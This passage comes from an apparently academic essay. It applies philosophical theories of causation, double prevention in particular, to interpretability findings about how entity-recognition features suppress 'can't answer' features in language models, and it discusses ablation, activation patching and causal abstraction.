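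Mumford and Anjum still have to explain why people say that a plant died from lack of water. They draw the powers acting on the plant as arrows pointing towards drowning or dehydration, with longer arrows for stronger powers. Watering balances the power of the air to draw moisture out of the leaves. When the watering stops, the remaining powers push towards dehydration, and the dry air kills the plant. People blame the lack of water because water was there before and would have restored the balance.

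They admit that people have no firm intuitions about double prevention itself, and they ask which theory has the less awkward consequences. Their case therefore depends on whether accepting action at a distance is more awkward than denying other causes that nobody would normally question.

### The toy circuit at K = 3

None of these philosophers discusses language models, so applying their views to the toy circuit extends them. At K = 3, K contributes −6 to R. This outweighs the question's input of 4, so R is inactive and adds 0 to the apology's score. The answer's score of 5 comes from other features.

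On the production view, K prevents R from becoming active but does not produce the answer. The case fits Dowe's definition of prevention if K is A, the question's push is x, and R's activity is B, because K's −6 interacts with the push of 4 inside R, and R would have been active without K's −6. In Mumford and Anjum's terms, K removes an arrow pointing towards the apology, and the remaining arrow of 5 produces the answer. The verdict would be the same at K = 1, where R is still active at 2, because weakening the apology also adds nothing to the 5.

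Hall's definition of production needs a correction before it gives this result. Suppose the question both pushes R and activates the sports features. The question alone is then insufficient for the answer, because without K the apology would win by 8 to 5. The minimally sufficient set contains the question and K, which would make K a producer. Hall noticed this problem in a diagram with the same layout, and he solves it by requiring that tracing the effect back one step at a time leads to the same producers. Just before the output, the sports features are sufficient for the answer, since the answer would win by 5 to 0 with nothing else active. K fails the requirement because the sports features trace back to the question and not to K.

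This verdict leaves out why the model answers one question and not the other. The answer's score is 5 in every row of the toy table, including the row for Batkin, where the model apologises, so what produces that score cannot by itself explain the difference. Hall allows for this by separating two questions about Suzy's broken window. One is what led up to the breaking, and the answer is that Suzy threw a rock. The other is why the window broke given that Billy had set out to stop her, and the answer is that he tripped. Similarly, K explains why the model answered given that the question was pushing it towards an apology.

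### Triggers, muscles and genes

Jonathan Schaffer thinks the production view excludes far too much. In *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), he argues that some causes, including some of the most familiar, have no physical or intrinsic connection to their effects. One of his examples is the firing of a gun. In the single-action revolver that is the leading example in *Absence and Abnormality*, the shooter first draws back the hammer, which is then under pressure to spring forward but is held back by a part called the sear. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way but supplies none of the force that drives the hammer forward, so it only stops the sear from preventing the shot.

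Muscles work similarly. When a nerve signals a muscle to contract, calcium in its cells shifts a protein that was blocking one kind of filament from gripping another. The filaments then pull, using energy that was already available. This mechanism moves the finger on the trigger, so there is double prevention in the shooter's hand as well as in the gun. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, adds an example from genetics, in which a molecule switches on a gene by preventing a repressor from keeping it off.

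If double preventers are not causes, then pulling the trigger does not cause a gun to fire, and nerves do not cause muscles to contract. Both claims are much harder to believe than the claim that Billy did not cause the bombing.

Dowe can accept the conclusion and explain why it sounds wrong. He already says that holding someone's head under water does not strictly cause their death, because it works by preventing them from getting oxygen. People often cannot tell whether a hidden mechanism involves a prevention, and they seldom need to, because a quasi-cause can serve as a means, as evidence and as part of an explanation just as a cause can. So when people call the trigger a cause, they may mean only that it is either a cause or a quasi-cause. This answer is consistent, but it makes genuine causation less important. An engineer who wants to know whether changing K would change the output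 does not need Dowe's distinction, and Dowe himself says that it matters only in metaphysics.

Hall has less to explain, because he counts dependence as a kind of causation and the firing depends on the trigger. Skow treats the two cases differently, counting the trigger as a cause but not Billy's shot.

Schaffer himself still thinks physical connection is relevant to causation. Lewis's later theory explains causation in terms of influence, roughly meaning that small changes in the cause would have made large changes in the effect. In *Causation, influence, and effluence*, Schaffer argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, and suggests that the theory lacks physical connection. His examples of disconnection are evidence that causation does not always require connection, but connection could still matter in some cases.

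### What production could mean inside a computation

The toy circuit differs from the bomber case in a way that could support counting K as a cause. Nothing passes between Billy's fight and Suzy's plane, but something passes between R and the output even when R is silent. On ordinary hardware, the machine computes R's zero, stores it as a pattern of bits, reads it back, multiplies it by 2 and adds the result to the apology's score. It then compares that score with the answer's. Each step moves electric charge and uses energy. If production means a physical process of the kind Dowe describes, K has an unbroken connection to the output at K = 3, and the silent R is part of it.

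If physical connection were enough for causation, however, too many things would count as causes. The machine also carries out multiplications for units that have no bearing on the answer. Kistler discusses a general form of this objection, that physical transmission is nearly everywhere, since even neighbouring objects exchange light. He proposes that an ordinary causal claim needs both a physical process between the events and a difference made by the relevant property. By this test, Billy's shot is not a cause, because no physical process connects it to the effect. K seems to be a cause, because the hardware supplies the process and the model would have apologised if K had been 0.

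But this result depends on facts about hardware that seem irrelevant. Some software skips multiplications by zero to save time. A network running on such software gives the same outputs from the same weights, but the physical process between a silent unit and the output may be different or missing. It would be strange if recognition caused an answer on one chip and not on another. Features also differ from units because the model runs without the dictionary. A feature at zero in the dictionary has no storage location of its own in the model, and the units whose pattern it helps describe may be very active.

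A production theorist could instead ignore the hardware and look only at the numbers. A component would then help produce a result if its contribution, meaning its activation multiplied by a weight, is nonzero. The silent R would contribute nothing, no matter how much work the machine did to compute the zero. This reading fits the way researchers draw attribution graphs, and its conclusions are the same for every machine.

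The difficulty is that contributions change with the choice of effect. At K = 1, K contributes −4 to the apology's score by way of R and nothing to the answer's score. But while R is active, the answer's lead over the apology is

5 − 2(4 − 2K) = −3 + 4K

When K = 1, the answer's lead is 1, and K has contributed 4 to it. K counts as a producer if the effect to explain is the answer's lead, but not if it is the answer's score. The lead is the better choice, because the output depends only on the difference between the scores.

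Using the lead still does not make K a producer at K = 3. The sum inside R is then below the threshold, so R's contribution is zero and no chain of nonzero contributions runs from K to either score. K would count as a producer of the lead when it half suppresses R but not when it suppresses R completely. Even if we accept this as a fact about production, it makes production a poor guide to how much recognition matters to the answer.

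Hall's definition suits a computation better because it requires only events and laws, and a network's fixed rules for updating its activations can serve as the laws. Applying the definition also requires deciding what counts as nothing happening. Hall's proof that nothing ever produces an omission relies on the assumption that a world with no events would stay that way. Many networks break this assumption because their units have built-in constants that can make them active without input. If the 4 in the toy circuit were such a constant, R would become active in an otherwise silent network unless K silenced it. K would then help produce R's silence by Hall's definition. K would still not produce the answer, because Hall does not allow omissions to be producers. Whether R's silence is an omission is less clear in a network than in Hall's diagrams, since one can recode a silent unit as an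 active one.

Whether something produces an effect also depends on the level of description. Hall describes a neuron that fires only when two others, c and d, both fire. Inside it, c's signal passes along a chain of smaller neurons, and d's signal only removes something that would have blocked the chain. He concludes that d helps produce the firing of the whole neuron but not of the last small neuron inside it, and that either description can be right in context. The toy circuit has the same form. If we draw a box around K's connection to R, R itself and the two scores, the box gives the answer only when it receives both the question and enough recognition. At that level K and the question together produce the answer, much as a finger on a trigger produces a shot. Inside the box, K is a double preventer. Researchers choose how finely to divide a network when they train a dictionary, so a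 coarser dictionary could turn K from a double preventer into a producer without any change to the model.

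## The view that counterfactual dependence is enough

How a researcher divides up the model can change whether K produces the answer, but not whether the answer depends on K. The model answers when K = 1 and apologises when an experimenter sets K to 0, however the researcher describes the parts in between. If dependence is enough for causation, recognition causes the answer about Jordan, and the absence of recognition causes the apology about Batkin.

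### Dependence on events and on absences

Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, introduce the view with a glass that shatters when struck. On the simplest version, the striking caused the shattering because the glass would not have shattered if it had not been struck.

To evaluate a claim about what would have happened, we need a rule for what else to change. In Lewis's theory, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but without C. To suppose that an event had not happened, we keep history unchanged until just before the event, remove it by a small "miracle", and then let the laws apply again. This blocks reasoning backwards from effects to causes, such as concluding that if K had been 0, the user must have asked about Batkin. Lewis's rule keeps the question about Jordan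 and changes only K. In a neural network, an experimenter can perform the miracle by overwriting one number during a run.

Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, notes that Lewis's earlier papers often read as if causes had to be positive events, but that he later defended causation by omission. In *Void and Object*, Lewis imagines a void, a region containing nothing, that would quickly kill anyone thrown into it. It is hard to deny that the absence of air and pressure would cause the death. But an absence is not a thing, so it cannot stand in a relation to the death. Lewis concludes that causation is not always a relation between two things. The death depends on whether there is air, and he takes that dependence to be enough for causation.

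This makes it easier to answer Armstrong's complaint that omissions are not part of nature's driving force. A defender of dependence can agree that missing recognition drives nothing and still call it a cause of the apology. But the defender must also accept the action at a distance and the sensitivity to surroundings that Hall objected to.

### Zero as a value

Structural equations put events and absences on the same footing. Each variable has one equation that fixes its value from the values of others. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, gives the example of an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee while a bodyguard, who has an antidote, does nothing. Let A = 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B = 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D = 1 if the victim dies. Then

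D = 1 if A = 1 and B = 0; otherwise D = 0

To find out what would have happened if the bodyguard had acted, one replaces B = 0 with B = 1 and leaves the other equations alone. D then becomes 0, so the death depends on B = 0 just as it depends on A = 1. The calculation does not take into account which of the two is an absence.

Hitchcock's examples are all poisonings, but the toy circuit has the same form. Each intervention below replaces one equation or input and leaves the rest unchanged, and the answer's score is 5 throughout.

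| Actual run | Actual output | Intervention | Apology score | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | apology | K set to 1 | 4 | answer |
| K = 0 | apology | question's push of 4 removed | 0 | answer |
| K = 1 | answer | K set to 0 | 8 | apology |
| K = 3 | answer | K set to 1 | 4 | answer |
| K = 3 | answer | R set to 2 | 4 | answer |
| K = 3 | answer | R set to 3 | 6 | apology |

On this view, K = 0 is a cause of the apology (first row) and K = 1 is a cause of the answer (third row). The last two rows seem to conflict over whether R = 0 is a cause of the answer when K = 3, because the answer depends on R being 0 instead of 3, but not on R being 0 instead of 2.

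Hitchcock's 2003 paper describes a case in which Susan steals a bicycle and the police arrest her. They would not have arrested her if she had bought the bicycle, but they would have if she had stolen skis. Hitchcock argues that there is no further fact about whether stealing the bicycle caused the arrest, only facts relative to an alternative. For a feature with many possible values, a causal claim should therefore name the contrast. For example, R's silence, as opposed to any activity above 2.5, causes the answer.

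Dependence also survives a change of notation that affects production. Suppose a researcher describes the circuit with an unfamiliarity variable N = 3 − K. The equation R = max(0, 4 − 2K) becomes

R = max(0, 2N − 2)

For Batkin, N is 3 and R is still 4. In this notation, unfamiliarity stimulates R and nothing is absent. A production theorist who looks only at the numbers would say that unfamiliarity produces the apology, where the other notation showed an absence, even though the dependence is the same in both. Hitchcock makes a related point with a variable whose zero value represents a victim's digestion working normally, which is a process, not an absence.

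Treating all dependence alike leaves out a difference that most people notice. The poisoning seems to explain the death by itself, while the bodyguard's inaction matters only because somebody had already poisoned the coffee. Hitchcock calls the second relation parasitic dependence and also finds it in prevention and double prevention. In the toy circuit, K affects the output only because the question is pushing R. Hitchcock declines to say whether parasitic dependence is genuine causation. A defender of the dependence view can accept the distinction and say that it separates two kinds of cause.

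### Interventions on a network

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines causation in terms of experimental interventions. An intervention on X changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. Woodward adds that such relations can be more or less stable. In the toy circuit, K is not a direct cause of the output, but intervening on K changes the output if R is left free to respond, so K is an indirect cause.

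This definition suits interpretability because researchers already test for counterfactual dependence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes activation patching, a standard experiment. A researcher runs a model on "The managers", records one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The manager". If the model now favours "are" over "is", the component affects the choice of verb. The same experiment can transfer an absence. In the toy circuit, a researcher could record K = 0 from the question about Batkin and insert it into the run about Jordan, where K is 1. R would rise from 2 to 4, and the model would apologise.

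Mueller also considers basing interpretability on the transfer of a conserved quantity, as Dowe does for physical causes. In some older kinds of network, this quantity could be related to a state that the network carries from one token to the next. For the transformer, the design behind most current language models, Mueller asks what the quantity could be but gives no answer. Counterfactuals, which are hard to test in a clinical trial, are easier to test in a network because the experimenter can read and change every value.

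Researchers still need a way to connect such changes to an explanation that people can follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in a sense, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since we have all its weights. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Roughly, interventions on the simple model must have the same results as the matching interventions on the detailed model.

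The toy circuit can be summarised with one variable, "recognised", which is "yes" when K is above 0.75 and "no" when it is below. The model answers if the value is "yes" and apologises if it is "no". Setting K to 0 corresponds to setting "recognised" to "no", and both lead to an apology. A summary that includes R could give it two values, "strong" above 2.5 and "weak" below. R = 0 and R = 2 would then both be "weak", so the summary would not distinguish an inactive preventer from one that is active but outweighed.

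In this framework, ablating K means replacing its equation with the constant 0, which Geiger and colleagues call a hard intervention. They treat ablation experiments as abstraction by a three-variable "collider", in which two variables each influence the third. For the toy circuit, the first two could be whether the name is famous and whether K is intact, and the third would be the output. The model answers only if both conditions hold.

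Ablating a real feature is less simple, because a feature usually spreads over many units that also carry other features. Suppose a feature's direction gives equal weight to two units. Removing the part of the activations that lies along this direction turns 3 and 1 into 1 and −1, but turns 5 and 1 into 2 and −2. The units' new values depend on their old ones, so the ablation can't be done by setting each unit to a constant. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to operations that turn an old mechanism into a new one, and show that some of these behave like hard interventions on a translated set of variables. This gives an exact meaning to setting a feature to zero while leaving the rest of the activations alone.

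### Events that create a threat and cancel it

Hitchcock's 2003 paper describes two assassins, Captain and Assistant. Captain shouts "Fire!" and Assistant shoots at Victim, who survives because he overheard the order and ducked. But without the order, nobody would have fired. Hitchcock asked many colleagues whether the order caused Victim to survive. Many had no clear intuition, and the rest split evenly. Those with a clear view often changed it when they heard the details in a different sequence.

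Victim's survival does not depend on Captain's order, so dependence alone gives no reason to call the order a cause, but Lewis's treatment of backups does. Suppose an assassin poisons some coffee, and a second assassin would have done so if the first had not. The victim's death does not depend on the first assassin's act. Lewis replied that the death depends on the poison being in the cup, that this depends on the first assassin, and that a chain of dependences is enough for causation. By the same reasoning, Captain's order is a cause of Victim's survival. Lewis accepted such results, but most people reject them in simpler cases, such as a poisoning that prompts a bodyguard to give the antidote.

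A name in a question could play the part of Captain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tokens of an unfamiliar name help activate the "can't answer" features, while a famous name also activates the recognition that inhibits them. To model this, let T be 1 if the question contains Jordan's name and 0 if it names nobody. Let the question alone push R by q, and let the name supply the rest of the original push of 4:

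K = T

R = max(0, q + (4 − q)T − 2K)

R is always 4 − 2 = 2 when the name is present, and q when it is absent. The answer's score is 5 either way, so the name can matter only through R.

| Push from the question (q) | Push from the name | Apology score, name present | Name present, K ablated | Name absent | Does the answer depend on the name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | yes |
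| 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | no |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | no |

The model answers whenever the name is present, and ablating K always brings back the apology. But the answer depends on the name only if q is above 2.5, that is, only if the question alone would have led to a refusal. Ablating K therefore shows that recognition is a cause of the answer, but not that the name is. To test the name, an experimenter would have to remove it while holding the sports features fixed, because in a real model the name also supports "Basketball".

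Hitchcock explains the conflicting intuitions by separating component effects from net effects. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots. For some groups of women, the net effect is a lower risk. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect, while a manufacturer trying to make it safer needs to know the component effect that bypasses pregnancy. In the row with q = 2, the name's two component effects on R cancel out, as feature F's did in the circuit modelled on Enemy's alarm clock. An engineer who plans to alter K still needs to know about both.

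His 2007 paper offers a rule for when dependence determines whether one thing causes another. He calls a variable's default the value one would expect without information about intervening causes. A set of connected variables is self-contained if each variable takes its default value whenever the variables that feed it within the set take theirs. He argues that people's judgments about causation closely follow dependence in self-contained sets. The row with q = 0 is self-contained if zero is the default for T, K and R, and answering is the default output. Without the name there is no recognition, R is zero and the model answers. Since the answer does not depend on the name, the name is not a cause of it.

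An earlier rule of Hitchcock's is less reliable here. It tests one route at a time by holding everything off that route at its actual value. This works for the two poisoners, because the death depends on the first once we hold fixed that the second did nothing. With q = 0, the name is not a cause of the answer under this rule. But suppose the name's push to R passes through an unfamiliar-name feature U. If we hold U at its actual value and remove the name, K falls to 0, R rises to 4 and the model apologises, so the name counts as a cause. Hitchcock acknowledges the same problem when he adds a step between the poison and the victim's death. In a network, a finer dictionary could add such a step and reverse the result.

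Mueller mentions theories by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther that deal explicitly with cases like these. The basic idea is to remove enough information to leave it open whether the effect occurs, and then check whether adding the cause settles that it does. In the rows with q = 2 and q = 0, the equations guarantee the answer with or without the name, so the effect is never open and the name cannot settle it. Applied strictly, however, the test also denies that K is a cause in these rows, because K always accompanies the name. An ablation breaks that link, and the model then apologises. This is a serious drawback for a researcher who wants to predict the result of an ablation.

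Hitchcock doubts that there is a single causal relation. Everyone agrees on what would have happened if Captain had kept quiet, and nobody thinks he deserves praise for saving Victim. Similarly, once a researcher has filled in the table, calling the name a cause would not help them predict what the model does.

### Causes that ablation misses

Mueller argues that counterfactual experiments, as researchers usually perform them, miss some causes in predictable ways. One reason is that the last event in a chain often doesn't depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it, as in Captain's order. Mueller's example, which he takes from Hall, is a hiker who survives by ducking a boulder but would also have survived if the boulder had never rolled.

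Mueller cites a result from Joseph Halpern that dependence carries from A through B to C if B lies on every path from A to C and every value B can take results from some value of A. In the original toy circuit, the chain from K through R to the output meets both conditions for values of R from 0 to 4, but the chain from the name through K does not, because the name also reaches R directly. Mueller expects most chains in real networks not to meet them, since many units jointly determine each activation and many paths bypass any one unit.

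This affects which features appear in an explanation. An earlier study traced how the language model Pythia 70M continues a numbered list with "4". The resulting circuit contained a fourth-layer feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the feature arose. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. He found features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers. Those fed features for increasing sequences. He also found features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts he used. This is one feature in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the parts by hand, but it supports his advice to keep some components that affect later features without affecting the output by themselves.

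The other reason is redundancy, which matters for double prevention because several features can silence the same preventer. Suppose two recognition features inhibit R:

R = max(0, 4 − 2K₁ − 2K₂)

If both features are 1, R is 0. Ablating either one raises R to 2, and the model still answers. Ablating both raises R to 4, and the model apologises. An experimenter who ablated one feature at a time and watched only the output would conclude that neither mattered.

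Mueller acknowledges that, when he wrote, nobody had shown that large language models contain causes that are fully redundant in this way. Effects in networks usually add up, so each component makes a measurable contribution. This is true when K₁ and K₂ are both 1, because ablating either one changes R from 0 to 2. If both are 2, however, ablating one raises the sum inside R from −4 to 0 but leaves R at 0, so even measuring R would not reveal the change. Recording a silent feature's input before the threshold can therefore reveal inhibition that its activation does not show.

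Backups create a similar problem, and researchers have found them in language models. If K₂ is silent but becomes active whenever K₁ is ablated, K₁ will seem to have no effect. Holding K₂ at zero during the ablation restores the dependence, as holding the second poisoner's inaction fixed does in Hitchcock's example.

To find more of these causes, Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. At K = 3, ablating R does nothing, but raising it to 3 shows that it can prevent the answer. However, a large enough increase in R would prevent the answer even if R was never likely to be active. Ablating K provides evidence that R could become active, because R then rises to 4 without direct intervention. Without such evidence, injection would make a great many inactive features candidate causes.

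Mueller also warns against setting components to zero without a reason, since a component may never normally take that value. He makes an exception for units whose default is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Later studies meet some of his recommendations, though perhaps not in response to him. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku record how features contribute to each other as well as to the output. In the Batkin experiment, Lindsey and colleagues increased the activity of recognition features that the question had not activated. Nguyen and colleagues trained gates on all of a model's components together, which let them search over sets of components instead of single ones. Redundancy could still mislead that search, because training that favors closed gates could close the gate on one of two redundant components and keep only the other.

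## Views that count only some double preventers as causes

The dependence view counts any double preventer whose removal would have changed the outcome as a cause, while Dowe's view counts none. Many philosophers want to say that pulling a trigger causes a shot but hesitate to say that Billy's fight with Enemy, hundreds of miles from Suzy, causes the bombing. They have tried to separate such cases by asking whether the preventer had already begun to act, how easily the dependence could have failed, and whether the arrangement's function is to produce the effect.

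### Blocking a preventer and interrupting one

Skow separates the cases by timing. If B is already holding C back when A stops it, A interrupts B and is a cause of what C then does. If A stops B before B starts holding C back, A only blocks B and is not a cause. In a cocked revolver, the sear is already holding the hammer back when the shooter pulls the trigger, so pulling it interrupts the sear. Enemy never held Suzy back, so Billy only blocked him.

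Skow's criterion requires A to interrupt something that is already preventing C, not something still on its way to doing so. He cites a true case in which a judge named Tally heard that the Skelton brothers were riding to kill a man called Ross, and that someone had sent Ross a warning by telegram. Tally telegraphed the operator in Ross's town not to deliver it, and the Skeltons killed Ross. Tally's act does not meet the criterion, because the warning was not yet keeping the Skeltons from Ross when he blocked it. Skow admits that people also use "preventing" loosely, just as someone driving to the shop for eggs may say he is making an omelette. The criterion needs the strict sense, in which he is not making the omelette until he starts cooking, and Skow accepts that there will be borderline cases.

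He first argues that the criterion sorts familiar examples correctly. If two pillars hold each other up and someone pushes one away, the push causes the other to fall. The pushed pillar was already supporting the other, so the push is an interruption. In another example, heavy rain in April stops lightning in May from starting a forest fire, and the forest burns in June instead. The rain does not seem to be a cause of the June fire, and it came before the May lightning had prevented anything.

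Skow's second argument is that Hall's objections from locality and transitivity, and the objection that omissions cannot be causes, apply only to blocking. Something that is holding C back must be connected to C, so whatever stops it acts nearby, though Skow concedes that this is not a proof. Blocking also involves an event that never happened, such as Enemy's attack, whereas a sear that stops pushing has changed, and a change is an event. A referee objected that if the trigger makes the sear change from pushing to not pushing, it also causes the sear not to push, which is an omission. Skow replies that only events have causes. Rain causes the ground to become wet but, strictly speaking, not the ground's being wet, which is a state.

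Transitivity fails when one event both creates a threat and cancels it. Suppose Billy runs to catch a branch falling towards a bottle, but trips. His running caused the trip but did not cause the bottle to break. Skow turns this into an interruption by having Billy kick a ball as he runs. Billy catches the branch for a moment, but the ball rebounds and hits him, and he drops the branch on the bottle. Skow says the running is now a cause of the breaking. This is less obvious than he suggests, because the branch would have broken the bottle slightly earlier if Billy had stayed where he was.

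The three replies, if they succeed, show only that interruption escapes some objections. Skow treats this as indirect evidence that interruption is causation, but Mumford and Anjum could still object that the finger on the trigger passes no power to the bullet. The criterion also implies that disconnecting a patient's life support causes the patient's death, though many people regard disconnecting it as allowing the patient to die. Skow suggests that causing a death can be morally equivalent to allowing it when the act only returns the patient to the state they would have been in without the machines, and leaving them in that state from the start would have been permissible.

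### Does recognition block or interrupt a refusal?

Skow does not discuss neural networks, but his criterion extends to them. In the toy circuit, recognition can only block, because R receives excitation from the question and inhibition from K in the same step. At K = 3, R is 0 from the start, and at K = 1 it is 2 without ever having been 4. In a transformer, however, each layer adds to a running list of activations that later layers read, so an early layer could begin a refusal that a later layer cancels.

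To find out, a researcher could record the "can't answer" features layer by layer, just before the model produces the first word of its reply. The table gives invented results.

| Layer | Batkin | Jordan, refusal begins and then stops | Jordan, refusal never begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A dictionary feature often belongs to a single layer, so the researcher would have to match features across layers or follow one direction through all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features were either inactive for Jordan or weaker than they were for Batkin. This finding is consistent with either Jordan column.

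Early activity in the refusal features would not be enough for Skow, because they must also have begun to prevent the answer. If they work only by giving refusal a higher score than "Basketball" at the output, they prevent nothing until the model compares the scores, and turning them off at layer 18 would be like stopping the telegram to Ross. But in Gemma 2, the unknown-entity feature also reduces attention to the name, which interferes with recall before the output. If recognition ended that interference and recall then went ahead, recognition would interrupt a preventer. The researcher should therefore also check whether attention to the name rises when the refusal features become less active.

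Interruption can also happen over several tokens. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal, many replies opened with refusal words and then answered anyway. The refusal had held the answer back for a few tokens, so whatever ended the refusal would count as a cause of the answer.

The criterion is less useful for predicting what a model will do. Suppose retraining moved recognition from layer 18 to layer 8, so that the refusal never began. The criterion would then no longer count recognition as a cause of the answer, even if ablating recognition still produced the same apology.

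### Stability

Woodward's definition of causation counts all double preventers on which the outcome depends, but he ranks these causal relations by stability. A relation is stable if the effect would still depend on the cause in many different circumstances. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, illustrates the idea with Romeo, who wants to reach Juliet. If there were a wall between them, he would climb it, so his intention is a stable cause of his reaching her. If he instead reached her by tripping and falling into her, the stumble would be an unstable cause, since it could easily have taken him somewhere else.

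Dependence through double prevention is often unstable because it requires a threat that would otherwise have succeeded. The bombing depends on Billy's shot only if Enemy would have received orders to attack, found Suzy and hit her plane without anyone else stopping him. If any of these conditions had failed, Suzy would have bombed the target even if Billy hadn't fired.

The lac operon is an exception because its double prevention is stable. It is a group of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to make the enzymes that digest lactose. A repressor protein keeps the genes off, and lactose turns them on by inactivating the repressor. Woodward counts lactose as a cause here and, as Skow reports, says that genetics texts do too. The cell makes the repressor and passes on the gene for it when it divides, so the repressor is not a chance threat like Enemy. Lactose therefore has the same effect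 in cell after cell, although the effect is much weaker when glucose is plentiful. Lactose also counts as a cause under Skow's criterion, since the repressor is already at work when the lactose arrives.

Skow disagrees with Woodward about a different case. Suzy pushes away one of the two pillars and the other falls. If Suzy had not pushed it and the room's temperature had been slightly different, a second person would have pushed it. The fall depends on Suzy's push, but a tiny change in temperature would remove that dependence. Her push still seems to Skow to be a cause. He takes Woodward's proposal as a claim about how people judge such cases, but he offers only his own judgment of this one, not a survey. A defender of stability could reply that the push would topple the other pillar at any temperature, and that only the claim about what would happen without the push is fragile.

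In the toy circuit, we can calculate how far the question's push on R can vary before the answer stops depending on K. Call the push q. With recognition intact, the answer wins if 2(q − 2K) < 5. Without recognition, the apology wins if 2q > 5. The answer depends on K when both are true:

2.5 < q < 2.5 + 2K

q can lie anywhere between 2.5 and 4.5 at K = 1, and anywhere between 2.5 and 8.5 at K = 3. Recognition is therefore a more stable cause when it silences R completely. A production theorist who counts nonzero contributions gets the opposite ranking.

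For a real model, a researcher could collect many questions that the model answers, set the recognition features to their level for unfamiliar names, and calculate

stability = answers that become refusals ÷ all answers tested

If 80 of 100 answers became refusals, the stability would be 0.8. The researcher should calculate it separately for different wordings, names and languages, because the mechanism could work for athletes but not for chemists, or in English but not in Korean, and an average could hide this. The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a few prompts, so it does not establish stability in this sense. There is also little refusal to suppress when the model completes a bare sentence about Batkin, because it guesses anyway.

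The score depends on which conditions the researcher includes. Adding bare sentences would lower it even if the model stayed the same. A researcher who cares only about a chat assistant has good reason to leave bare sentences out, but that reason comes from how people use the model, not from the circuit.

### Function and fine-tuning

Lombrozo suggests that intentions and functions also affect how willing people are to call something a cause. In one of her stories, Alice throws a juggling ball at a stereo's "on" button. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol steps on it, so the music plays. Alice sets off the process that starts the music, and Carol is the double preventer. Lombrozo gave 64 people this story or a similar one about ordering pens, and varied whether the characters acted deliberately. They rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it was to say that each character caused the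 outcome. When both acted on purpose, the ratings for the two causes did not differ reliably. When both acted by accident, the double preventer's rating was significantly lower.

Carol's intention to start the music might have made her more noticeable. To test this, Lombrozo asked 239 people about versions in which the characters wanted the outcome but brought it about through a nervous slip. The double preventer's average rating fell from 4.59 for deliberate acts to 3.88 for slips, while the other cause's rating hardly changed, so it seems to matter whether the act itself was purposeful. But the gap between the two causes grew only in the story about pens, not in the one about the stereo.

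A third experiment, with 192 people, replaced the characters with chemicals in shrimp and coatings on furniture. In the shrimp story, chemical A makes the skin reflect ultraviolet light, B neutralises A, and C binds to B. Some participants also read that the shrimp had evolved to eat the foods containing A and C because reflecting the light helps them control their temperature. Information about function raised the ratings for double preventers but not for the chemicals that produced the effect directly. Double preventers still scored lower overall than direct producers, at 3.96 against 5.43. Participants answered only 77% of the comprehension questions about the specific event correctly, so some ratings may reflect confusion.

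Lombrozo's explanation, which she calls exportable dependence, is that people look for causes that will help them predict and control other situations. A person who wants the music on will usually find another way to turn it on if the first one fails, and a part that evolution or a designer selected for an effect will tend to produce it again. On this explanation, function matters because it is a sign of stability.

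For a language model, the corresponding question is whether training made recognition inhibit refusals more strongly because this improved the model's replies. Fine-tuning could have done this, since a model that refused every question would fail on the ones it could answer. But the recognition features may predate fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues used dictionaries that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma before its chat fine-tuning, and the features they found still affected the chat model's refusals. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, recognition could have originally had the function of helping recall and later gained the function of permitting answers.

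Researchers could compare the inhibition before and after fine-tuning. They could also fine-tune a copy on refusals alone, without any examples that reward answering questions about famous people. If the inhibition developed anyway, it would probably be a side effect.

If fine-tuning selected the inhibition because it permits correct answers, then permitting the false answer about Karpathy's paper is not its function. A view that requires function would therefore count recognition as a cause of the correct answer about Jordan but not of the false one about Karpathy's paper, which is hard to believe. If function matters because it is a sign of stability, the view does not need to mention it, since a researcher can measure how reliably recognition releases answers of both kinds.

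### Experiments on causal judgment

Later experiments suggest that the alternatives people imagine also affect their judgments. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) uses a story in which Mike knocks a bottle and Peter bumps into Jack, who was about to catch it. People tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter did not. In one of the experiments, 408 people watched a video of a double prevention. Some then described what had happened, and others imagined what would have happened without the double preventer. *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention* (O'Neill, Quillien and Henne, 2022) fits a model to the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's values for people who described the events were 0.89 for the productive cause and 0.44 for the double preventer. For people who imagined the alternative, they were 0.78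 for the productive cause and 0.59 for the double preventer.

In their model, people imagine several ways events could have gone and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across them. Peter makes a difference only in the versions where Jack tries to catch the bottle, so he should seem more of a cause when people would expect Jack to try. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction with 626 people in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*.

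| Version of the story | Mike's rating | Peter's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jack can reach the bottle, Peter bumps him by accident | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Jack is a skilled juggler, Peter pushes him on purpose | 0.69 | 0.60 |
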